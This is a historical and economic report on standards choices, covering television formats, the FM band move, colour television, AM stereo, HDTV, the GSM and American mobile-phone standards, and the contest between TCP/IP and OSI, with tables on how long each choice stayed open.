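Measured from demonstration, television's open period began in January 1926, when John Logie Baird showed his system to scientists in London. In 1935 a government committee under Lord Selsdon recommended a trial of his system against Marconi-EMI's, which the BBC began when its television service opened on 2 November 1936. Baird's pictures had 240 lines. In his main studio, a camera shot ordinary film, which a machine developed in about a minute and then scanned, so the camera could hardly move. Marconi-EMI's electronic cameras produced 405-line pictures without film and could work outdoors.

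The trial lasted three months and cost viewers almost nothing, because only a few hundred households had sets and those sets could switch between the two formats. Britain then kept 405 lines as its only format until 1964, when BBC2 opened with the 625 lines that most of continental Europe already used. The last 405-line transmitters closed in January 1985.

In the United States the FCC waited for the industry to agree. It offered to allow limited commercial television from September 1940, but withdrew the offer when RCA began a sales campaign for sets in its own 441-line format. The manufacturers Philco and DuMont opposed that format. At the FCC's urging, the set makers' trade association then formed the National Television System Committee (NTSC). At least 140 people advised it on engineering, according to the Early Television Museum. The committee settled on 525 lines, and commercial service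 began in that format on 1 July 1941. Americans had bought only about 8,000 sets before the war stopped production, according to the trade newsletter Television Digest (1950).

### Moving FM radio

FM radio carries sound by varying the frequency of a radio wave, whereas AM varies its strength. Static mostly disturbs a wave's strength, so an FM set can reject it. The inventor Edwin Armstrong first publicly demonstrated his FM system in 1935. In 1940 the FCC assigned FM forty channels between 42 and 50 megahertz (MHz), partly by taking a channel from television, and commercial broadcasting began in January 1941.

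In June 1945 the FCC ordered FM to move to a band starting at 88 MHz. It feared that sunspots would make the upper atmosphere reflect signals from distant stations, drowning out local ones. The FCC forecast no such interference above 84 MHz. At 53 MHz, it forecast 470 hours over the next sunspot cycle if that cycle resembled the last one, and up to 2,650 hours if it matched the worst on record. If all those hours fell in the three worst years, there would be interference between 2% and 10% of the time in those years.

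Many engineers opposed moving FM to new frequencies. *Rainbow in the Sky* (Slotten, 1996) reports that an industry panel voted 17 to 3 in 1944 to leave it where it was. Armstrong also found a mistake in the work of Kenneth Norton, whose forecasts the FCC relied on. Norton had assumed that signals from South America could reach the United States in one bounce off the atmosphere over the equator. But the equator is about 3,000 miles from the big eastern cities, and a bounce covers at most 2,200 miles. Norton admitted the error but kept his conclusion. Slotten thinks FM's defenders should have argued less about physics and more about cost and delay.

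The FCC put the number of people with FM sets at about 400,000, while Slotten gives 500,000 as the generally accepted figure. None of those sets could receive the new band without a converter, which the FCC expected to cost about $10. But most also received AM, and the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *FM Radio* estimates that perhaps 30,000 received only the old FM band, so the move made only a small share of the sets useless.

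The FCC seems to have understood that it had to act quickly. Television Digest (1945) reported that the agency did not want FM to stay in the old band long enough for the public to demand that it remain there. In 1946 the set maker Zenith asked for some of the old band back, but its opponents could already answer that manufacturers had designed most transmitters and receivers for the new one. Television Digest reported that the FCC refused. A House committee held hearings on a similar proposal in 1948, but Congress did not adopt it.

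FM then went into a long decline. The FCC's *19th annual report* (1954) shows that the number of authorized commercial FM stations fell from 1,020 in mid-1948 to 601 in mid-1953, while AM stations rose from about 2,030 to 2,584. FM's audience did not overtake AM's until 1979.

Armstrong blamed RCA, which he believed was protecting its investments in AM and television. But Slotten found that RCA and its network, NBC, opposed the move. CBS supported it, mainly because CBS wanted to push television into higher frequencies, where it could develop colour. The FCC also gave FM at least 90 channels, more than the 75 the industry had asked for.

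The move hurt FM, because few sets for the new band reached the shops before 1950, but it explains only part of the 34-year wait. Armstrong himself put the delay at a little over two years. Manufacturers were busy making AM sets and then televisions, and many FM stations repeated an AM station's programmes. FM recovered after 1957 as the AM band filled up. Stereo arrived in 1961, and in the mid-1960s the FCC began requiring separate programmes in large cities. Funk points out in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* that rock and roll gained more from better sound than earlier popular music had.

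### Colour television

When the FCC chose a colour system, Americans owned nearly thirty times as many television sets as they had owned FM sets in 1945.

CBS first broadcast in colour in August 1940. Its camera filmed through a spinning wheel of red, blue and green filters, and a matching wheel turned in front of the viewer's screen. The eye had to blend three separate images, so CBS raised the number of scans from 60 a second to 144 to prevent flicker. To fit the signal into an ordinary channel, it cut the picture to 405 lines. A colour set therefore had to draw 29,160 lines a second, compared with 15,750 for a black-and-white set, so existing sets could not show CBS's colour programmes even in black and white.

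The FCC turned down CBS's color television system in 1941 and again after a second request in 1946. The second time, it largely accepted RCA's arguments, according to Time's *Color Line*. RCA said that CBS's mechanical system had little room for improvement, although RCA's own electronic system was still four or five years from the market.

The table shows how the number of TV sets in use grew in the meantime. The figures come from the Early Television Museum's *Estimated U.S. TV Sets and Stations*. The last column multiplies them by $25, the price Time's *Color Enigma* gave for an adapter that would let an existing set show CBS's broadcasts in black and white.

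| End of year | Television sets | Share of homes | Cost of adapting every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 44,000 | 0.1% | $1 million |
| 1947 | 222,000 | 0.5% | $6 million |
| 1948 | 1.2 million | 2.6% | $30 million |
| 1949 | 4.2 million | 9.1% | $105 million |
| 1950 | 11.7 million | 25.3% | $292 million |
| 1951 | 17.0 million | 37.1% | $426 million |
| 1952 | 24.3 million | 52.9% | $608 million |

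The 1946 figure may be too high, since Television Digest counted fewer than 15,000 sales up to then. The Radio Annual (1964) gives 27.3 million sets for 1953, although its figures for earlier years are lower than the museum's.

The FCC held new hearings from September 1949 to May 1950. RCA and a smaller company, Color Television Incorporated, offered systems that existing sets could receive in black and white, but the FCC judged their pictures too poor. It also worried that more delay would make the CBS system too expensive to introduce. In September 1950 it tried to gain time by asking manufacturers to make all new sets able to receive both the existing format and CBS's. If they had complied, 40% of sets in use could have received CBS's broadcasts within a year, at the rate sets were selling.

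The manufacturers refused, and the FCC had no power to compel them. The FCC adopted the CBS system in October 1950. RCA sued and lost in the Supreme Court in May 1951, but by then manufacturers had sold about half a million incompatible sets a month for seven more months.

CBS began commercial colour broadcasts on 25 June 1951, when more than 10.5 million television sets could not receive them. According to the Early Television Museum, the only colour set that went on sale was priced at $499.95, and CBS shipped about 200 and sold about 100. The broadcasts attracted no advertisers. In October a federal official asked CBS to stop making colour sets to save materials for the Korean War, and CBS ended the broadcasts. Allen DuMont, a rival manufacturer, thought the request had rescued CBS from an embarrassing failure.

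In March 1953 CBS told Congress that it had no plans to bring back its colour system. A revived NTSC had meanwhile developed a system based on RCA's, which sent an ordinary black-and-white picture and added the colour information in a form that older sets ignored. The FCC adopted it on 17 December 1953. Existing sets therefore kept working, but colour spread slowly. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Color Television* reports that only 10% of American homes had a colour set by 1965.

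CBS probably lost mainly because of the sets already in use, which gave broadcasters, advertisers and set makers good reason to stay away. The war and RCA's lawsuit also hurt its chances. CBS would have had a much better chance in 1946, when adapting every set would have cost about $1 million, but its equipment was less developed then.

In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer add a regulator to Arthur's model of competing technologies. The regulator knows that one standard suits more buyers than the other, but not which. If it cares mostly about future users, it should wait until the leader is about to lock in, then pay for enough sales of the other standard to halve the lead. If lock-in comes at a lead of 50 sales, that means paying for 25. If the leader is the better standard, it will soon recover, so a mistake does little harm. A regulator that cares mostly about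 current owners should back the leader straight away.

Cabral and Kretschmer think colour television called for patience, because so many future viewers would live with the result. This resembles David's advice to delay commitment. But the longer the regulator waits, the more it takes to help the standard that is behind. Halving the lead that incompatible sets had over CBS sets at the end of 1950 would have taken nearly six million CBS sets.

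### Leaving AM stereo to the market

AM stations began to want stereo in the 1970s, as music listeners moved to FM. Five companies offered incompatible systems. The FCC chose Magnavox's in 1980, withdrew the choice after objections, and in March 1982 let each station use whichever system it liked. A listener might then have needed different receivers for two stations in the same city. By the mid-1980s the contest was mainly between Motorola and the engineer Leonard Kahn. In 1992 Congress ordered the FCC to pick a standard, and in 1993 the FCC chose Motorola's.

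FM stereo had gone much faster. An industry committee began comparing systems in 1959, the FCC set a standard in April 1961, and stations started broadcasting in stereo that June. By 1965, a quarter of commercial FM stations offered it. The 1982 decision looks like a mistake by comparison, though a standard might not have brought back AM's listeners, because AM had already lost its lead to FM.

### High-definition television

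High-definition television (HDTV) has about twice as many lines as older formats. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, started developing it in the 1960s and demonstrated it in the United States in 1981. NHK's system used an analogue signal, which varied continuously with the picture. Japan began broadcasting HDTV by satellite for eight hours a day in 1991, before digital methods were ready, and later had to replace the system with a digital one. The analogue service closed in 2007.

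American broadcasters asked the FCC to study HDTV in 1987, partly to stop it from giving unused television channels to mobile radio. The FCC set up an advisory committee to test competing systems, all of them analogue at first. In June 1990 the manufacturer General Instrument proposed a fully digital system, which could fit HDTV into an ordinary channel by sending mainly the parts of the picture that had changed. The committee dropped analogue HDTV in 1993, the remaining teams combined their designs, and the FCC adopted a digital standard in December 1996.

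The delay helped because the committee used it to test systems and drop weak ones. The FCC had also waited on AM stereo, but without any process for reaching a decision.

Greenstein reported in 1994 that many observers wanted HDTV to work with existing colour sets, even if that meant a worse picture. The FCC had already decided instead to lend each station a second channel, so that old and new broadcasts could run side by side until viewers had changed their equipment.

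The US switch to digital television took longer than planned. Digital broadcasts began in 1998, and the government hoped to end analogue ones in 2006. Congress later set the date at 17 February 2009, then postponed it to 12 June because the subsidy for converter boxes had run short. It had set aside $1.5 billion for $40 coupons towards the boxes and later provided up to $650 million more. Stations had to run two transmitters for years. The government raised about $19 billion in 2008 by auctioning frequencies that television was leaving.

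The change was still easier than adapting sets to CBS colour would have been. The $25 adapter of 1950 would have cost about $220 in 2009 money, several times the price of a converter box. By 2009 most homes also had cable or satellite and needed no box.

### How long each choice stayed open

| Choice | Closing date | Demonstration clock | Service clock | When it reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television format, Britain | 1937 | 11 years | Under 1 year | 1964 |
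| Black-and-white format, United States | 1941 | 15 years | Closed as service began | 1987 |
| FM band, United States | 1945–1948 | 10–13 years | 4–7 years | Still settled |
| Colour system, United States | 1953 | 25 years | 2 years | 1987 |
| AM stereo, United States | 1993 | 16 years | 11 years | Still settled |
| HDTV, United States | 1996 | 15 years | Closed before service began | 2017 |
| HDTV, Japan | 2007 (provisional) | 26 years | 16 years | Still settled |

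The FM window closed in 1945 if it ended with the FCC's order, or in 1948 if it ended with the last serious attempt in Congress to change that order. For colour television, the demonstration clock starts with Baird's 1928 demonstration and the service clock with CBS's commercial broadcasts of 1951. Starting the service clock at the launch of commercial black-and-white television in 1941 would lengthen it to 12 years. For AM stereo, the demonstration clock starts with industry tests in 1977 and the service clock with the first regular broadcasts in 1982. Both HDTV demonstration clocks start in 1981. The American HDTV choice reopened when the FCC allowed stations to adopt a newer digital standard that existing sets could not receive. This time, the FCC required stations that switched to keep offering their main channel in the old format.

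## Digital mobile phones: one European standard, several American ones

European governments and telephone companies chose a digital standard for mobile phones in 1987, more than four years before the first commercial service opened. American regulators had imposed a single standard on the first mobile phones, much as they had on television, but they let each company choose its own standard for the digital phones of the 1990s. Engineers group mobile phone systems into generations. The first, from around 1980, was analogue, the second was digital, and the third and fourth added faster data.

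### How Europe chose

In the early 1980s state-owned monopolies ran most European telephone services and protected their countries' equipment makers. Neighbouring countries often had incompatible mobile systems, so few phones worked abroad. A world radio conference in 1979 had opened new frequencies above 890 MHz, and in 1982 the Dutch and Nordic telephone administrations proposed using them for a single European system. CEPT, an association of 26 countries' postal and telephone administrations, set up a working group called the Groupe Spécial Mobile, or GSM. The initials later stood for Global System for Mobile Communications.

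Thomas Haug, who chaired the group for ten years, recalls in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that CEPT's members rarely agreed unanimously and often ignored its standards. Many people doubted that the project was realistic.

The hardest decision was how calls should share the radio band. Most delegations wanted narrowband time division (TDMA), in which several phones take turns on one channel. In the final design, eight phones share a channel and each transmits for about half a millisecond at a time. The French manufacturer Alcatel proposed a wideband system, which spread signals over a much broader range of frequencies. It gave good results, but much of the technology was proprietary.

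French researchers tested prototypes in Paris in the winter of 1986–87, and the group met in Madeira that February. Thirteen delegations backed narrowband, and only France and Germany held out. Officials from both countries spent the spring trying to join the majority, according to *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) by Philippe Dupuis, who led the French delegation. Ministers from France, Germany, Italy and Britain accepted narrowband in Bonn on 19 May 1987. They also called for an agreement among operators, which Britain had requested, and insisted at France's request on slow frequency hopping, in which a phone keeps changing channel so that no call stays long on one with bad reception.

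### Who promised what

| Date in 1987 | Who made the commitment | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|
| February | Delegates to the GSM group | Digital transmission in time slots, with narrowband as a working assumption |
| 19 May | Four governments | Supporting narrowband GSM in their own countries |
| 25 June | Member states of the European Community | Reserving frequencies for a common digital system by 1 January 1991 |
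| 7 September | Fifteen operators from 13 countries | Building networks to the agreed standard and opening them in 1991 |

Of these, only the June commitment was law. The Council of the European Communities made it in *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987), which required a common specification, digital speech, and a service that customers could use in other member states. The directive did not name GSM or any radio technique. A separate, non-binding recommendation set targets of covering major cities by 1993 and the main routes between them by 1995.

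The operators' agreement tied the reserved frequencies to GSM and also covered countries outside the Community, such as Finland and Norway. In Ericsson's *All agreed*, the British official Stephen Temple explains that the promise to use one standard gave manufacturers a market to plan for, and the promise of a date gave the industry momentum. Ten contracts for network equipment followed in autumn 1988, according to Hillebrand's *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (2007).

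The European standard locked in early because only a few dozen people made the decision. Most operators were national monopolies, so once they had agreed, a manufacturer with another system had almost no buyers in Western Europe. Much of the mobile market in France and Germany was also untapped, because their manufacturers had opposed adopting other countries' analogue systems. As a result, more of the band was free and fewer customers had equipment to replace.

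Engineers then took three years to write the 6,000 pages of specifications needed for the first networks. Some systems were running in 1991, but Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones* dates the first commercial service to January 1992, when the Finnish operator Radiolinja opened. By the end of that year, 13 networks were operating.

### The American choice

The FCC approved a single analogue system, AMPS, in the early 1980s and licensed two companies in each area. In 1988 it allowed them to add other technologies as long as they kept serving analogue phones. Their trade association backed an American form of time division (TDMA) in 1989, so the United States came close to having one digital standard too. But Qualcomm, a young company, was promoting code division (CDMA), and the industry accepted it as a second standard in 1993.

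In CDMA, many phones transmit on the same frequencies at once, and each multiplies its signal by its own code. Suppose phone A has the code (+1, +1) and phone B has (+1, −1). To send +1, A transmits (+1, +1), and to send −1, B transmits (−1, +1). The base station receives the sum, (0, +2). To recover A's signal, it multiplies those numbers by A's code and takes the average, which is (0 + 2) ÷ 2 = +1. Doing the same with B's code gives (0 − 2) ÷ 2 = −1. Real codes are much longer. CDMA could usually fit more calls into the same frequencies than TDMA or GSM.

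In 1994 the FCC set aside 120 MHz for new digital services. It began auctioning the main licences that December and left the choice of standard to the buyers. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) lists four digital standards in use: CDMA, TDMA, GSM and iDEN. By 2003 the first three had nearly equal coverage across the country, although no regulator had required it.

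### Adoption, prices and coverage

Europe moved faster at first, with more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993. When the FCC finished its first main auction in March 1995, every European country already had at least one GSM operator. That lead cannot all be due to the single standard, because American companies had to wait for their licences.

Two statistical studies try to separate the effect of standards from other differences between countries. *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (Gruber and Verboven, 2001) covers 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. In its more detailed models, competition between analogue systems cut the annual growth of adoption by six or seven percentage points, though one of the simpler models showed no effect. The estimates for digital systems also suggest that a single standard sped up adoption, but only eight countries had competing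 digital systems and the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive.

*Entry, Standards and Competition* (Koski and Kretschmer, 2005) uses data on 32 industrialized countries from 1991 to 2000, with 25 of them in the main estimates. Countries that required a single digital standard launched service earlier and adopted it faster, but had higher prices. Koski and Kretschmer suggest that competitors with incompatible networks cut prices more to win customers who would then find it difficult to leave.

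This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The effect on adoption was statistically significant only after a correction for differences in launch dates. Taken literally, the price estimate implies that a single standard made calls thousands of times more expensive, so at most its direction is informative. The countries that required GSM were mostly those whose operators had promised to start service by 1991, so it is hard to separate the effect of the standard from that of the deadline. Nokia, a leading maker of GSM equipment, paid for part of the research.

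American customers also paid to receive calls, which Koski and Kretschmer found slowed adoption. An early FCC report found no significant fall in established companies' per-minute charges after the new licences, though cheaper packages became more common. By the mid-2000s adoption was similar on both sides of the Atlantic, and roaming within the United States had become almost seamless. A single standard probably sped up Europe's start, but the advantage was temporary.

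### Backing the leader or the laggard

Cabral and Kretschmer apply their model to mobile phones as well as colour television. In the model, a patient regulator should halve the leading standard's lead just before lock-in. This seems perverse, since the leader is more likely to be the better standard.

Suppose 51 of every 100 buyers lean towards the better standard, the regulator does not know which standard is better, and lock-in happens once one standard leads by 50 sales. Cabral and Kretschmer's formulas then give these chances that the better standard wins.

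| What the regulator does | Chance that the better standard wins |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% |
| Halves the lead when it reaches 20 | 89% |
| Cancels the lead when it reaches 48 | 88% |
| Halves the lead when it reaches 48 | 93% |

A lead of 48 makes it about 87% likely that the leader is the better standard. Cancelling the lead discards this information, whereas halving it keeps the leader ahead and gives the other standard time to recover if early sales were misleading. Acting at 20 is less useful because the regulator has learned less.

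An impatient regulator backs the leader because that helps more existing users. If A has 1,000 users and B has 600, and each user gains £2 when someone joins the same network, a new A customer is worth £2,000 to existing users and a new B customer only £1,200. For regulators who are neither very patient nor very impatient, Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that it may be best not to intervene. They think Europe and the United States may have had different time horizons.

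Europe followed neither rule. It chose a standard before any sales, when the regulator in the model would have no information. But the GSM group had field test results, and it judged the candidates on criteria such as call quality, cost and efficient use of frequencies. The model also assumes that each standard's quality is fixed, so it leaves out the main argument for the American approach, that competition between standards encourages firms to improve them.

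Cabral and Salant (2009) analyse that argument in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*. In their model, two firms that share a standard also share every improvement to it, so each has a reason to leave the research to the other.

Suppose an improved technology would be worth £50 million to each firm if they shared it, and the rival has an even chance of inventing it. Under a common standard, a firm's own success matters only if the rival fails, so success is worth £25 million on average. With separate standards, a firm that succeeds alone can bargain for more when the two later agree to share, perhaps £60 million to the rival's £40 million. Its success is worth £60 million if the rival fails and £10 million if the rival also succeeds, since it gets £50 million instead of £40 million. The average is £35 million. Consumers also gain under some conditions, even after allowing for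 the cost of incompatible networks.

CDMA fits this argument, since the two main third-generation standards, Europe's WCDMA and the American CDMA2000, both used it rather than GSM's radio technique. Gruber and Verboven thought the American policy might have slowed adoption while giving CDMA a chance to develop. But a government mandate also helped CDMA, because South Korea gave it an early market by requiring it as the national standard. Dupuis believes that without frequency hopping, CDMA would soon have replaced GSM.

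### A new choice with each generation

Mobile networks are rebuilt more often than electrical plugs are changed. In *GSM MOU* (2007) Temple puts the natural cycle between generations at 10 to 12 years. Customers replace their phones every few years, and each new generation usually gets extra frequencies, so operators can run old and new networks side by side, with phones that work on both acting as gateways. The old generation can still last a long time. In 2007 Temple counted some 20 million very light GSM users in Europe who would be expensive to move.

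Europe chose a common system again in 1998, when its telecommunications ministers endorsed one for third-generation phones. The standards body behind WCDMA weighted its members' votes by their European sales, which favoured European manufacturers. After Qualcomm objected, the European authorities allowed other standards, but no operator used the rival CDMA2000 in Europe's third-generation bands. Operators then missed the 2002 deadline for opening WCDMA networks. By January 2003 CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide and WCDMA had 160,000, partly because existing CDMA operators could upgrade cheaply. Gandal and his colleagues warned that Europe's policy might prove very costly, but WCDMA later overtook CDMA2000.

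The two sides adopted the same standard, LTE, for the fourth generation. Verizon, the largest American CDMA operator, chose it in 2007, and Qualcomm gave up its own successor to CDMA2000 a year later. Sprint opened a network using another system, WiMAX, in 2008, but decided in 2011 to move to LTE. The American contest ended about three years after the first service began.

The carriers then closed their competing networks. AT&T had already shut down its TDMA and analogue networks in 2008, once the FCC no longer required analogue service, and it closed its GSM network at the start of 2017. In 2022, Verizon shut down its CDMA network and T-Mobile shut down the one it had acquired with Sprint.

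European law changed more slowly than the technology. The frequencies reserved in 1987 stayed closed to newer systems until the European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive 2009/114/EC* (2009), which gave member states until May 2010 to open them.

| Choice | Closing date | Demonstration clock | Service clock | When it reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-generation standard, Europe | 1987 | Under 1 year | Closed before service began | 1998, for the next generation |
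| Reserved GSM frequencies, Europe | 1987 | Under 1 year | Closed before service began | 2009 |
| Second-generation standard, United States | None | – | – | – |
| Fourth-generation standard, United States | 2011 (provisional) | – | 3 years | – |

For Europe, this report counts the time from demonstration to standard from the Paris tests of 1986–87. Counting from 1979, when Japan opened a cellular telephone service, would lengthen it to eight years. The 1987 standard meets the twenty-year test only as a choice for second-generation networks, which still used GSM two decades later. As a choice of what European operators would build next, it lasted 11 years, too short to count as closed.

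## Internet protocols: TCP/IP against OSI

Many of the telephone administrations that agreed on GSM in 1987 also backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a common standard for linking computers. OSI failed, and computer networks settled on TCP/IP, which the US Defense Department had paid for and the US government had planned to retire.

### How the two families worked

A network protocol is a set of rules that computers follow when they exchange data. When someone sends a photograph of 1.46 million bytes, software on the sender's computer that follows the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) cuts the file into 1,000 numbered packets. Software following the Internet Protocol (IP) puts the addresses of both computers on each packet, and machines called routers pass the packets from one network to the next. The packets may take different routes and arrive out of order. The receiving computer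 sorts them by number and acknowledges the ones it has, and the sender's computer resends any that are missing.

Engineers call these independent packets datagrams. Telephone engineers preferred virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a path before any data moves, as it does for a telephone call. According to the historian Andrew Russell's *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies favoured virtual circuits to protect their existing revenues.

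Both protocol families divide the work into layers, so that engineers can replace, say, the cables without rewriting the e-mail program. TCP/IP has four layers and grew out of a working network. OSI has seven, and its committees agreed on them before writing most of the protocols.

### Two projects, 1974 to 1984

Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design for TCP in 1974. Kahn worked for the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's research arm, which had created the first packet network, the ARPANET, in 1969. Cerf chaired an international group of researchers that in 1975 proposed a datagram standard to the CCITT, the standards body of the world's telephone administrations. The CCITT rejected the proposal as too risky and untested, and the next year it published X.25, a standard based on virtual circuits. Cerf resigned as chairman and joined ARPA, where he and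 Kahn had to persuade only a small community of contractors.

Other members of the group turned to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed a new ISO committee on networks, with American and French support. They hoped to open the market to competitors of IBM and the telephone monopolies. Delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in early 1978, and ISO published the seven-layer plan as a standard in 1984.

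By then TCP/IP was in daily use. ARPA had paid researchers to add it to popular operating systems, including the version of Unix developed at Berkeley, which many universities ran. On 1 January 1983 the agency stopped supporting the ARPANET's original protocol, so its contractors all had to switch their computers to TCP/IP at the same time to stay connected. In *The Battle Between Standards*, Maathuis and Smit note that the community planned the change for several years and that it went surprisingly smoothly.

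### Official backing for OSI

In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department accepted the advice. In August 1988 the Commerce Department issued a purchasing standard, the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought network equipment for the jobs the standard covered, such as e-mail and file transfer.

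*GOSIP Overview*, a 1991 report by a government contractor, says officials wanted the rule to encourage manufacturers to develop OSI products, cut costs in the long run, and make equipment from different suppliers work together. The report treats TCP/IP as on its way out and lists nine other countries that had adopted or were preparing similar profiles, including Britain, France, West Germany and Japan.

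Large firms had their own reasons to support OSI. General Motors, for example, had a mixture of largely incompatible machines across dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers. The Computer History Museum records that DEC, a major computer maker, moved its network products to OSI in 1987. TCP/IP was a less obvious choice for a business because the managers of the internet's government-subsidized backbone did not allow commercial traffic until 1992.

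Even the internet's leaders expected to accommodate OSI. In *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, Cerf and Mills (1990) discussed how the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's standards, would help integrate OSI into the internet.

The American rule was weaker than it looked. The *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), issued by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, let agencies keep buying other protocols as well "for the indefinite future". Department heads could also grant waivers, and nobody had to replace equipment that already worked.

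From 1985, however, the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds university research, required any university that used its money for an internet connection to run TCP/IP. Universities could comply at once, while agencies that wanted OSI in 1991 had few certified products to choose from, and *GOSIP Overview* acknowledges that those were immature.

### Committees, options and prices

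ISO's rules let any interested party take part in designing OSI, and hundreds of engineers did. Each standard had to pass through four stages of drafting. Delegates argued over details as small as the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". IBM had a competing system, and John Day, an American delegate, recalled that its representatives skilfully exploited quarrels among the other delegates.

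When the computer and telephone engineers could not agree on whether to use datagrams or virtual circuits, they put both into OSI. The transport layer, which does the job of TCP, had five versions. A trade magazine calculated in 1987 that a full test of one transport product would involve 100 million scenarios. Two manufacturers could both follow the standards and still sell incompatible equipment. Government profiles were supposed to solve this by choosing among the options, but some countries chose datagrams and others virtual circuits.

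OSI was also expensive to learn about. ISO sold paper copies of its standards, while anyone could get the TCP/IP documents and much of the software for little or nothing. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was the more complete and elaborate design, but that a computing manager would naturally choose the free one that was ready to load.

GSM, like OSI, came out of committees, but its operators controlled the frequencies and were almost the only possible buyers in Western Europe. OSI's sponsors had no comparable control over buyers. A university department could load TCP/IP on its computers without a licence, and by 1989 users of the Dutch research network SURFnet had forced its managers to allow the protocols.

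### The revolt of 1992 and the end of the mandate

By 1992 the internet was running short of addresses. An IP address had 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. Cerf and Kahn's design also made it hard for routers to keep track of the growing number of networks. The internet's governing board recommended replacing IP with a protocol based on CLNP, OSI's datagram protocol, which had much longer addresses.

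That July, hundreds of engineers protested at an IETF meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and then forced a change of leadership. David Clark of MIT told them that the community rejected voting and believed in "rough consensus and running code", a line Russell (2014) puts at the head of his chapter on the dispute.

Russell thinks the engineers were so prejudiced against OSI that they rejected its good ideas along with the bad. Dave Crocker (2013), who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, disputes this in *OSI*. He believes CLNP had a reasonable chance until the board chose it without letting the community finish comparing the candidates. Later events partly support him, since the IETF considered several proposals, including one built on CLNP, and picked a different one in July 1994.

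European governments gave up their OSI-only policies the same year. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) ended the American requirement in May 1995, after a proposal in September 1994. Agencies could then buy any networking products based on open, voluntary standards, including the IETF's.

### Bad committees, a head start or a better product?

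Russell gives an institutional explanation, that OSI's designers had to reconcile the conflicting aims of computer companies, telephone monopolies and governments. In a later book, he contrasted them with the internet's designers, who had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department, as Andrew Sullivan summarizes it in an online discussion quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026).

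Noel Chiappa, who saw the contest first-hand, thinks Russell's history is accurate but too concerned with committees (*OSI*, 2013). He gives more weight to TCP/IP's head start, because a bigger network lets each user reach more people. Richard Bennett argues in *Ken Olsen's impact on the Internet* (2011) that the internet "won by default". He thinks having a working network rather than none matters far more than whether that network runs comfortably today or barely runs but might improve in ten years.

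Maathuis and Smit ask whether customers simply chose the better product. Following Liebowitz and Margolis, they compare what expert reviewers wrote at the time. The reviews were mixed. In 1988 one expert rated TCP as capable as its OSI equivalent but thought TCP/IP's programs for e-mail and file transfer were years behind. OSI was also stronger on security, while TCP/IP was better on speed, price, simplicity and availability. Maathuis and Smit conclude that TCP/IP's victory was not a case of third-degree path dependence, meaning an inferior outcome that could have been avoided.

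They also doubt that harmful lock-in occurred, since networks did change protocols when they had reason to. Their examples are the ARPANET in 1983 and SURFnet, which added a TCP/IP backbone in 1992. Neither example is very convincing. The ARPANET changed because the agency that paid for it gave its users no choice, and SURFnet was joining the larger network, so the network effect encouraged the change.

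The effects of quality and timing are also hard to separate. Many reviewers rated OSI lower because products were late or missing, and TCP/IP had improved through years of use. OSI was late because of its committees, and it could not recover because TCP/IP was already widely installed. In 1994 NIST itself wrote that things might have turned out quite differently if competitively priced OSI products had been widely available before TCP/IP became entrenched.

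Figures for multinational companies suggest that OSI was already behind TCP/IP when the American purchasing rule took effect. TCP/IP products carried 15% of these companies' network traffic in 1989 and an estimated 18% in 1991, while OSI products carried 2% and 4%. Most of the rest presumably ran on manufacturers' own systems, such as IBM's, so the market as a whole was still open. But the rule, like the late discounts in Arthur's model, probably came too late to change many buyers' choices.

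### The cost of changing later

The design that the IETF picked in 1994 became IP version 6 (IPv6), and its first full specification appeared at the end of 1995. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different addresses. The older version is called IPv4.

A computer with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Early adopters of IPv6 therefore had to keep IPv4 running or pay for translation equipment, and they gained little until others moved. Nobody could set a date for the whole internet to switch, as one agency had done for a few hundred computers in 1983.

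A workaround called network address translation reduced the pressure to switch to IPv6, much as travel adaptors reduced the pressure to change plugs. Engineers published the method in 1994, before IPv6 had a specification. It lets thousands of connections share one public address. Suppose a laptop and a phone in the same house both load a web page. Each has a private address that works only inside the house. The home router replaces both with its own public address and adds a number, say 50001 for the laptop and 50002 for the phone. When the replies arrive, the router uses those numbers to pass each one to the right device.

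The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, but two years later IPv6 still carried only about 1% of internet traffic. Ford (2026) reports in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%, about thirty years after the IPv6 specification.

Google's figure is at the high end. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, explains that Google's figure counts people using its services, and that adoption is very uneven around the world. ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* (2026) gives 43.13% from APNIC's own measurements and 40.1% from the network company Cloudflare. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, points out that IPv6 makes up only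 about 10% of traffic at the Seattle internet exchange, one of the larger places where networks connect. He suspects Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube.

### A faster contest inside the office

Companies had to choose how to link machines within a building as well as between sites. They could use a data exchange, or data PBX, a switch that connected office terminals to computers on request, much as a private telephone exchange connects calls. Or they could use a local area network, in which many computers exchange data over a fast shared connection. The most common type was Ethernet, developed at Xerox.

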